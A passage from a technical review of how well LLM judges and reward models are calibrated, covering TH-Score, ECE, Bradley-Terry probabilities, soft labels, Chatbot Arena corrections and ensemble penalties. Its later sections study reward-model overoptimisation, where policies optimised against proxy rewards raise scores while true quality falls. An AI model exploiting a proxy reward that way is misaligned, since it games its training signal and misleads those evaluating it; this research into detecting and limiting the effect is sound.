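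### The TH-Score

Tian and colleagues object that ECE gives weight to every level of confidence, although users mostly act on the extremes. Their alternative, the TH-Score, looks only at verdicts whose confidence is within ε of 100% or of 0%, with ε normally set at 10 points:

TH = (e^(a − 0.5) − 1) × s.

Here a is the accuracy of those verdicts and s is their share of all verdicts, in percent. GPT-4.1 gave 38.0% of its verdicts a confidence in this range and was right on 83.5% of them, so the formula gives 0.397 × 38.0 = 15.1. The published score is 7.55, about half of that. The other published scores are also about half of what the formula gives, so the ranking is unaffected. The scores of the two best models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, are swapped between the paper's main results and its breakdown by ε, so it is unclear which came first.

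The TH-Score measures how much a user gains by accepting every verdict above 90% confidence, which is different from calibration. The judge from the earlier example gave 70 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 56 were right, and 30 at 60%, for a TH-Score of 24.5. If it had claimed 95% on all 100 verdicts, 74 of which were right, the score would rise to 27.1. The recalibrated version, which reports 80% and 60% and is right exactly that often, scores zero because none of its verdicts reaches 90%. The score is also flawed at low confidence, where a correct verdict at 5% raises it as much as a correct one at 95%.

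The accuracy and share of verdicts in each confidence range are more useful than the score. GPT-4.1 was right on all of its verdicts in the 5-point range, but these were 1.1% of the total. It was right on 83.5% in the 10-point range and 69.2% in the 15-point range, which held 74.3% of its verdicts. Its stated confidence was therefore informative, though the differences were concentrated near the top of the scale. With ε at 10 points, Llama 3.3 70B was right on only 53.6% of its most confident verdicts, which made up 43% of the total.

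### How each way of reading confidence fails

Stated confidence clusters at a few high values. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) examined models that answered questions and rated their own answers. On one set of questions, the median model of 33 gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of items. A threshold of 50 separated almost no items, while thresholds between 90 and 95 worked for 28 or 29 of the 33 models. The order of a judge's reply may make this worse. Tian and colleagues' prompt asks for the explanation last, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand gives a number before writing any argument.

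Agreement across repeated samples is a poor measure of confidence when a judge makes the same mistake every time. GPT-4.1's majority answer was right on only 63% of pairs, but its accuracy and ECE imply that about 98% of its ten replies agreed on a typical pair. Radharapu and colleagues found that the ECE of most judges was lowest at about ten samples and that judges tended to become more overconfident with more.

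For a judge that answers at once, sampling and token probabilities measure nearly the same thing, since each sample is a draw from the distribution that the token probabilities describe. Their ECEs were within five points of each other for all eight models that have both. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than either, by 6 to 15 points, for six of the seven models that answer without lengthy reasoning, and did worse only for Mistral-Nemo. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* also found stated probabilities better calibrated, with an average error per bin of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. When the token probability of the first answer was about 3%, that answer won 31% of the time.

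Part of this advantage is that judges' stated confidence tends to be 89% where their token probabilities are 95% or more. Token probabilities are also becoming less available. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

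### Judges that reason before the verdict

The three most accurate judges in the August 2025 test all reason before they answer. They also had the lowest ECEs with stated confidence, mainly because they were right more often. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, had similar average stated confidence (about 89% and 86%), but R1 was right on 77% of pairs and V3 on 50%. Tan and colleagues likewise found that o3-mini's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 70.6% at low reasoning effort to 80.9% at high effort. When confidence is always near 90%, such a gain in accuracy is enough to lower the ECE.

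Reasoning can make repeated sampling more informative, because the model works through the problem afresh each time and may reach a different verdict. Sampling cut the ECE of R1-Distill-Llama, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, from 31.0 to 15.1, but slightly raised the ECE of Qwen3-235B and o3-mini.

More reasoning sometimes makes calibration worse. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to assess how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Accuracy was 48.7% with reasoning alone and 89.3% when the models could search for evidence. Reasoning helps on JudgeBench but hurt here, perhaps because thinking longer can find a faulty step in a proof but can't supply a missing fact.

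Hsiao had ten models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources, across nine tasks with 300 examples each. Adding a free-form reasoning step alone to the prompt changed the calibration error by less than half a point. Adding a sentence that told the judge it had been overconfident in the past lowered the error by about 4 points. This warning requires no labels, but it is the same whether or not the judge is overconfident, so it could make a well-calibrated judge underconfident.

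### Newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models released up to early 2026. The benchmark has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of specific words from well-known books, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The model picks one of four options and states the probability that it is right. Each model answered all the questions three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

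| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 8.6 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 34.4 |

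Guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Newer models did not always do better; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, came last. Raising GPT-5's effort from low to standard improved its Brier score, but raising it further did not.

These numbers look much better than those for judges, but the task differs in two ways. First, the unanswerable questions are easy to recognise, so a model can get a good Brier score by reporting 25% confidence on them and high confidence elsewhere. The pairs in JudgeBench have no such cue. Second, the models rated their own answers instead of another model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models are more confident in an answer they gave themselves than in the identical answer from a user, whether or not it is correct. A grader that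 states how likely someone else's solution is to be right might therefore be less overconfident than the models in ConfidenceBench. This applies less to a judge that picks a winner and rates its confidence in that choice, because the verdict is its own answer.

Direct tests of newer judges give mixed results. Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra once on each JudgeBench pair, and it was right on 93.1%. When its confidence was at least 90%, it was wrong 2.0% of the time. Its discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, was 0.907, compared with about 0.58 for Llama 70B's stated confidence in the study by Radharapu and colleagues. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had a confidence of at least 90% on 68% of its errors, compared with 25% for GPT-6.

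Hsiao found no clear progress in calibration at checking texts against their sources. With a plain prompt, the calibration error averaged 11.3 points for five older models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 11.0 points for five newer ones, from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 had an error of 12.7 points, compared with 8.0 for GPT-4o.

### What drives the gap

Task difficulty affects overconfidence most. GPT-4o's error was 8.0 points on source checking and 39.3 on JudgeBench, and a change of scoring rule could remove at most 25 points of the difference. On 200 general responses with no reference text, GPT-5.4, a 2026 judge, agreed with the human labels 56% of the time at an average confidence of 0.96, so it was 40 points overconfident on a task that it couldn't do. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that answer questions. Their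 average confidence was 88% and their accuracy 79%, and the gap grew on harder questions because confidence fell less than accuracy.

JudgeBench also selects for difficulty. Tan and colleagues built it only from questions that GPT-4o sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. When they built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on the second set than on the first, so the second set was harder in general. A judge that is well calibrated on an ordinary mix of questions could look overconfident on questions selected this way, so its ECE on JudgeBench is a poor guide to how overconfident it would be on everyday chat answers.

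Wrong labels can also make a judge look overconfident. Li and colleagues took a sample of 240 answers from a hallucination benchmark, and a team member who could not see the labels or the verdicts rechecked those that JEV or GPT-6 had apparently misjudged. After the recheck, GPT-6's errors fell from 32 to 4 and its accuracy rose from 87% to 98%. If GPT-6 had reported 98% confidence in every verdict, it would have looked 11 points overconfident under the original labels.

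In the August 2025 test, the choice of elicitation method changes the ECE by 5 to 15 points for most judges and by more for a few. That is enough to change a threshold but too little to explain errors of 40 points or more. Small samples explain even less, since they add only a few points to the ECE. An accuracy near 77% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test can't reliably rank the top three judges, though it can tell GPT-4o from Qwen3-235B. Noise is a bigger concern in Afrin and Shihab (2026), whose test sets had 24 items each. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* reports Brier scores from 0.125 to 0.875 for eight small open judges on eight tasks. The average was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 50%.

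Training is a plausible cause of overconfidence, but the evidence is less direct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* suggests that RLHF may teach models to sound sure because people prefer confident answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* finds that instruction-tuned models are worse calibrated than base models, which have not had that further training, and that the chat format is not the main reason. Both papers study models that answer questions rather than judge answers. A direct test would compare the same model as a judge before and after this training, but Tian and colleagues included no base models.

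## Whether reward models' probabilities match human preferences

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. The model is calibrated if people choose that answer as often as the formula predicts, for example 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2.

Training pushes the rewards towards this. Suppose the data contain 100 pairs so alike that the model gives them all the same gap g, and raters chose the first answer in 70 of them. The average loss is

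−0.7 log σ(g) − 0.3 log σ(−g),

which is lowest where σ(g) = 0.7, at a gap of 0.85. Sun and colleagues prove a general version for neural networks. If the true reward is smooth enough and training comes close to the lowest possible loss, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows. Their bound on the error shrinks roughly as n^(−b/(b+d)), where d is the number of dimensions in the text's numerical representation and b is larger for smoother rewards. With b = 2 and d = 100, halving the bound takes about 2⁵¹ times as many comparisons. The theorem therefore describes the limit and guarantees little for a dataset of 100,000 pairs.

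### What can go wrong in the fit

The most common problem is probably overfitting. Once a network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss. The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 2, and 0.02 when it is higher by 4, so training keeps widening the gaps. If the model ranks only 70% of new pairs correctly, a gap of 4 on those pairs still gives a predicted probability of 98%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, makes the same point about classifiers, that a loss which is lowest in expectation for the true probabilities doesn't guarantee that the trained network will output them.

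Random labelling errors push a reward model's probabilities toward 50%. If raters pick the wrong answer by accident 10% of the time, an answer that 90% of people really prefer wins only 82% of the comparisons, and a perfectly fitted reward model predicts 82%. The test labels usually contain the same errors, so the expected calibration error (ECE) wouldn't reveal the difference.

The formula also assumes that raters' judgements vary by the same amount on every prompt. If their variation has scale s, the probability that they prefer an answer whose quality is higher by 1 is σ(1/s). That is 88% on a factual question with s = 0.5 and 62% on a matter of taste with s = 2. A flexible network can account for this by learning wider score gaps on factual questions, but it has to infer the scale from pairs that each have one label. A correction fitted afterwards to all prompts together can't fix errors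 in scale that affect only some of them. Roitman adds that such a correction goes out of date when training changes the answers the reward model scores.

Some preferences can't be represented by giving each answer a single score. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, which can happen when people care about different qualities. In a Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, but the gaps from A to B, B to C and C to A must add up to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, however much data is used.

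### The 2022 measurements and soft labels

In April 2022, Anthropic published an early check of these probabilities in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai, Jones and colleagues plotted how often their reward models, which they called preference models, agreed with held-out human choices at each score gap between two answers, and compared the curve with the Bradley-Terry prediction. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the prediction closely, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The researchers cared about this because they planned to use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps matters. The test comparisons came from the same data collection as the training ones, so the result is weak evidence about other raters or other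 kinds of answer.

Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels on harmlessness with labels from a language model. The model saw a written principle and two answers and had to choose one. The researchers took its probabilities for the two options and used them directly as training targets. These are soft labels, in contrast to hard labels, which are always 0 or 1. With a soft label q for answer A, the loss on a pair is

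−q log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A),

and it is lowest at a gap of log(q / (1 − q)). A label of 0.7 asks for a gap of 0.85, and a label of 0.99 asks for 4.6. A hard label asks for an infinite gap.

Hard labels from many people do no harm on average, because 70 votes out of 100 for A have the same effect as a soft label of 0.7. But if a language model gives A a 70% probability on each of 100 similar pairs and always picks the more probable answer, all 100 hard labels favour A, whereas soft labels keep the 30% probability of B. *Constitutional AI* reports better results with soft labels than with hard ones, and attributes this to the labeller's probabilities being fairly well calibrated.

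A reward model learns its labeller's confidence, even when that confidence is too high. If people prefer A 70% of the time and the labeller says 95%, the reward gap is 2.9 instead of 0.85. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 then optimises towards odds of 19 to 1, where people's choices imply 2.3 to 1. In "Constitutional AI", the labeller was overconfident when it reasoned step by step before choosing, because its written reasoning usually committed it to one answer and pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers clamped the labels to between 40% and 60%, and found that without clamping the trained models gave more extreme responses.

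Clamping limits the damage because no label can imply a reward gap above 0.41, but it doesn't calibrate the labels. After clamping, a labeller that is right 90% of the time on easy pairs and 60% on hard ones gives both nearly the same label. Temperature scaling would preserve the difference, but fitting the temperature requires some human labels.

### A distribution of scores instead of one

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops the single reward and predicts a distribution over scores from 1 to 9. It fine-tunes Qwen 2.5 language models on 130,000 preference pairs. The prompt asks for a score, and the probabilities that the model gives to the digits 1 to 9, rescaled to sum to one, are the distribution. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

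P(A over B) = Σₛ p_A(s) · P(score of B < s).

Training raises the logarithm of the probability that the preferred answer scores higher than the other. Suppose answer A is equally likely to score 7 or 8, and answer B is independently equally likely to score 6 or 7. A wins three of the four combinations and ties the fourth, so the formula gives A 0.75 and B 0. A true win probability must also split the tie, which gives A 0.875 and B 0.125.

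Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the scores follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, with a fixed width. More flexible distributions can represent more, including preferences that form a circle. Suppose answer A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, with each score equally likely. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, but all three have an average score of 5. The paper uses that average as the reward in its benchmark tests, which discards the extra information.

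A second training method, region flooding, also labels each answer "good", "normal" or "bad", corresponding to scores of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. A simple version would train on a good answer paired with a bad one by counting only the probability that the first scores 7–9 and the second 1–3. This would not reward the model for giving the good answer a 9 rather than a 7. Flooding widens the block of score pairs that count into a triangle, which restores the incentive to score the two answers further apart.

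The calibration test on RewardBench gave these results for the 32-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, before this training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained on preference pairs | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained with region flooding | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The test groups the scores into the three tiers and compares them with tier labels that GPT-4o and people verified. Its accuracy column can't be the share of correctly ranked pairs, because on RewardBench's ordinary pairwise test the model without flooding did better, at 91.3% against 88.9%. The ECE therefore measures how well the model's scores identify good, normal and bad answers, not how well they predict which of two answers people prefer.

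Most of the improvement seems to come from higher accuracy. If the models are overconfident throughout, adding accuracy and ECE, as for the LLM judges on JudgeBench, gives average confidences of 96%, 92% and 96%, so confidence changed little while accuracy rose closer to it. The flooding model also had an advantage on this test, because most of its tier labels in training came from GPT-4o's ratings and GPT-4o helped verify the test labels. Some of the gain may reflect learning GPT-4o's boundary between normal and good.

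The calibration test leaves out Bradley-Terry models because their rewards have no tiers. In a separate comparison on the same Qwen model, replacing the new loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. This supports using the method to rank answers but doesn't show which loss gives better win probabilities.

### Learning from users' reactions

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model without preference pairs. It uses gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to classify users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, by how they react to the previous answer. Because only about 1% of follow-up messages in an initial sample were clearly positive, compared with 17% negative, an engaged follow-up question also counts as mild approval. Dropping the unclear cases leaves 186,000 answers,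 rated on a four-level scale from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4).

The reward model estimates the probability that the level exceeds 1, the probability that it exceeds 2, and the probability that it exceeds 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected level. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6.

Users' reactions contain systematic errors, which more data won't average out. For example, some users complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels based on such complaints, 0.3% of the total. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter version of their model without the corrections, its accuracy on pairs where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

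WildReward tested calibration on the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs that each have a designated better answer. It fitted Platt scaling to the gap between the two answers' rewards on half of the pairs and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. That comparison favours WildReward only if ArmoRM's gaps were fitted in the same way. Accuracy was higher when the gap was large, at 87% on the pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half of them, compared with 77 or 78% on all pairs.

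The two ECE figures measure different things:

| | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the confidence is about | The tier of one answer | Which of two answers is better |
| Ground truth | Tier labels verified by GPT-4o and people | The benchmark's designated better answer |
| Correction fitted on the benchmark | None reported | Platt scaling on half of the pairs |
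| ECE | 5.2% | 2.8% |

The lower figure doesn't show that WildReward is better calibrated, because Platt scaling on one half of a benchmark should bring the average confidence on the other half close to the accuracy for almost any reward model. A fairer test of WildReward would fit the correction on one benchmark and measure the ECE on another. Neither figure measures how closely a win probability matches the share of people who prefer an answer, though the 2022 measurement came closer to doing so.

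Peng and colleagues also tested whether a given reward means the same thing on different prompts. Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the overall level of rewards for each prompt, so rejecting every answer with a reward below 2 may apply a different standard to each prompt. On 948 answers that users had received well or badly, WildReward separated the two groups much better than reward models trained on pairs of answers. An advantage for WildReward was expected, but its size is hard to interpret because the test labels came from the same procedure as WildReward's training labels. Sun and colleagues propose asking raters to compare answers to different prompts, which would put all rewards on a common scale without a new kind of label.

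### Chatbot Arena scores as a target

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use "calibrating" to mean a different kind of repair. They had five reward models score chatbots' answers to 805 questions, then compared each chatbot's average reward with its rating on Chatbot Arena. Higher rewards generally went with higher ratings, but some chatbots got far higher rewards than their ratings justified. One was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model that its developers had tuned on preference data.

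Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings also imply win rates. Chatbot O should beat chatbot R with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O) / 400)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in other units, with a reward gap of 1 equal to 174 Elo points. Zhu and colleagues correct the reward model in three steps:

1. Collect answers from the overrated chatbot and a reference chatbot, GPT-4o mini, to 20,000 prompts, and score them.
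2. Find the one number that, added to all the overrated chatbot's rewards, makes its average predicted win rate equal the Elo win rate.
3. Label the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, using the adjusted rewards, and train the reward model further on these labels.

Suppose a reward model's score gaps on three prompts are 3, 1 and −1 in favour of the overrated chatbot, whose Elo rating is 100 points lower than the other chatbot's. The reward model predicts an average win rate of 65% for the overrated chatbot, while the Elo ratings imply 36%. Subtracting about 1.9 from each gap brings the average down to 36% and reverses the label on the second prompt.

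The target is an average over all prompts for one pair of chatbots, so the method removes a bias towards a particular chatbot's answers. It doesn't check whether answers given an 80% chance of being preferred are preferred 80% of the time. Suppose people split evenly on every prompt, and a reward model gives the first chatbot 90% on half of the prompts and 10% on the rest. The first chatbot's average win rate is 50%, as equal ratings imply, so the method would change nothing, though every probability is wrong by 40 points.

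The correction improved ranking somewhat. The score of Skywork's reward model, the most biased of the five, rose from 69.9% to 71.5% on RM-Bench and from 68.7% to 73.9% on the benchmark's chat questions. Part of these gains could come from the extra training alone, so Zhu and colleagues also trained each model on unadjusted labels. Compared with these controls, the correction raised average RM-Bench scores by 0 to 1.5 points.

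A single offset per chatbot is also a coarse correction. When Zhu and colleagues sorted the prompts into six types, the mismatch between predicted and Elo win rates was almost three times as large on factual questions as on mathematics and reasoning. Using a separate offset for each type raised Skywork's score to 72.3%, from 71.4% with a single offset.

The adjustment also changed which style the labels favoured. Before it, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in preferred answers as in rejected ones, and afterwards 0.6 times as often. Lowering every reward for one chatbot penalises whatever that chatbot tends to write, even on prompts where people like it.

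## What optimising against a reward model does to its scores

The calibration tests so far use ordinary language model answers. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning favour answers with high scores, and this selection can make a calibrated reward model overconfident even if the model and the prompts stay the same.

Suppose a reward model scores each answer by its estimated probability of being right, and users send two equally common kinds of prompt. On the first kind, 80% of answers score 0.9, and 95% of those are right. On the second, 20% score 0.9, and 70% of those are right. All other answers score lower. If the developer samples one answer per prompt, four-fifths of the answers that score 0.9 come from the first kind. Overall, 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are right, so that score is calibrated.

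With best-of-8, the developer gets an answer that scores 0.9 whenever at least one of the eight samples does. That is almost certain on the first kind of prompt and has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83% on the second. The second kind now supplies 45% of the answers that score 0.9, up from 20%, and the share that are right falls to

(1.00 × 0.95 + 0.83 × 0.70) / (1.00 + 0.83) = 0.84.

Sampling more answers lowers it further, towards 82.5%. The extra attempts mostly add answers from the prompts where a score of 0.9 means least.

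### Calibration within each prompt

The score fails because 0.9 has a different meaning on each kind of prompt. A stricter condition prevents this. For every prompt x and every score s,

P(right | prompt x, score s) = s.

A reward model that met this condition would have given those answers 0.95 on the first kind of prompt and 0.7 on the second. Best-of-n would then leave the scores calibrated, because it chooses by score alone. A winner with score s is a random draw from the answers to that prompt with score s, so it is right with probability s. But checking the condition requires many labelled answers to each prompt, and most preference datasets have one comparison per prompt.

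In theory the condition also holds after reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because two answers with the same score keep their relative frequencies at the optimum. But in practice training changes the network's weights, so raising the probability of one answer also raises the probability of similar ones, including kinds of answer that the reference model almost never wrote.

Suppose that, on one prompt, one in a thousand answers scoring 0.9 is a long bulleted list, and only 20% of these lists are right. The other answers scoring 0.9 are right just over 90% of the time, so the score is calibrated on this prompt. If training makes half of the answers scoring 0.9 lists, only 55% of the answers with that score will be right. A calibration set of a few hundred answers collected before training would probably have contained no lists.

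### The overoptimisation experiments

Overoptimisation means raising a reward model's score past the point where true quality stops rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a design that later studies have reused. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score for its answers.

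They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The parameter a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the improvement reverses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about n = 1,400, and falls to 1.16 by n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000.

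Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their scores stayed useful under more optimisation. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning only made training stop earlier, without raising the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

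Recalibration probably would not have prevented the decline. The proxies were miscalibrated because the gold model's labels were always 0 or 1, so Gao and colleagues used temperature scaling to fit each proxy's scores to the gold model's probabilities on held-out pairs. They did this after the experiments, and the proxy scores still rose while the gold scores fell. Doing it beforehand would have left best-of-n unchanged, and they expect it would have made little difference to reinforcement learning.

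They distinguish two reasons why the scores part ways. The first is noise. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both have a mean of zero, then the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score z is

z × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

When noise in the proxy score has the same variance as true quality, half of any gain in the score is real. Shrinking the scores by half would calibrate them. Quality would still rise with more optimisation, so such noise can't explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher at lengths where the extra text no longer helps.

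The gold model leaves out the errors people make when they label, so these curves probably understate the problem in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. These methods use no separate reward model, which suggests that the pattern is more general. Correcting for answer length during training did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

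### Penalising disagreement

In principle, the right scores would not overstate true reward under optimisation. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each answer's score is its expected true reward, given all the training comparisons. Any policy that chooses answers using those comparisons then has an average true reward equal to its average score, however hard it optimises. An answer that appears in no comparison gets a score equal to the average reward.

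Real reward models extrapolate to unfamiliar answers and sometimes score them far above average. This is the reason to use conservative scores, which mark an answer down when the reward model has little basis for judging it. The usual sign that it has little basis is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same task.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, r_k of k reward models:

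- Mean: (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- Worst case: the lowest rᵢ
- Variance penalty: mean − λ × variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

The table shows two answers scored by five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, 6.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| B | 2.5, 2.6, 2.4, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The mean picks A because one model gave it a very high score, while the other two rules pick B.

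Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles had final gold scores about 30% higher than the average single proxy, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. Ensembles using the worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but those using the mean did when the labels were noisy. These percentages compare results at the end of a very long search, so the gap would have been smaller if the search with a single proxy had stopped at its peak gold score.

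In reinforcement learning with PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single proxy reward model, eliminating it took a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

A conservative score is deliberately miscalibrated. If the scores of five models are normally distributed around the correct value with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest, which the worst-case rule uses, is about 0.6 too low on average. Conservative rules also lower the scores of good but unusual answers, and Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case rule can reduce performance for this reason.

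Five reward models also take about five times the compute of one. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, reduce the compute with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method keeps a network's original weights W fixed and trains a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, often with less than 1% as many parameters as the network. All members of the ensemble share W, and each has its own correction.

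Zhai and colleagues found that such members were too alike to reveal uncertainty, so they added a term to the training objective that makes them differ. It stacks the members' A matrices and divides the nuclear norm of the stack (the sum of its singular values) by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For two members whose A matrices each have one row of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular. Training pushes the ratio up. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

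r − λ(u − ū),

where r is the ensemble's score, u is the standard deviation of the members' scores, and ū is the average of u over earlier answers. An answer on which the members disagree by an average amount has no penalty.

Zhai and colleagues add this penalty because the KL penalty on a single answer, β log(π/π_ref), can become a bonus. If training has cut the probability of a bad answer from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹, the logarithm is −2.3, so the answer gets a bonus of 2.3β whenever the model still produces it. The bonus matters little if the reward is low, but if the reward model overrates the answer, the inflated reward adds to the bonus. Zhai and colleagues report that their method reduced overoptimisation in summarisation and conversation. The conversation result is weaker evidence, because the gold model there had 3 billion parameters and the reward model it was meant to check had 7 billion.

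*UMM-RM* (2025) describes other designs that need little compute. One puts several small output layers on a single shared network, but a comparison with LoRA ensembles found that the LoRA ensembles resisted exploitation better. Another averages the weights of several reward models into one. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, but it gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

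### Errors that every member makes

An ensemble can only flag an error on which its members disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how often members disagree. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, which performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest were right on an average of 69.2% of pairs in the helpfulness task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

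The differences between reward models became apparent when the models were used to select answers. Given the same 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different winners more than half the time. Each reward model scored its own best-of-n winner higher than other reward models did, and the gap was widest between models from different pretraining runs. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model with new seeds, as Coste and colleagues did, therefore misses some of the uncertainty.

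Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than single reward models or ensembles that shared one pretrained model. When best-of-n sampling used an ensemble from different pretraining runs to choose a summary, a larger reward model preferred that summary to an ordinary one 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model. The larger model's score also fell least often during reinforcement learning against ensembles from different pretraining runs.

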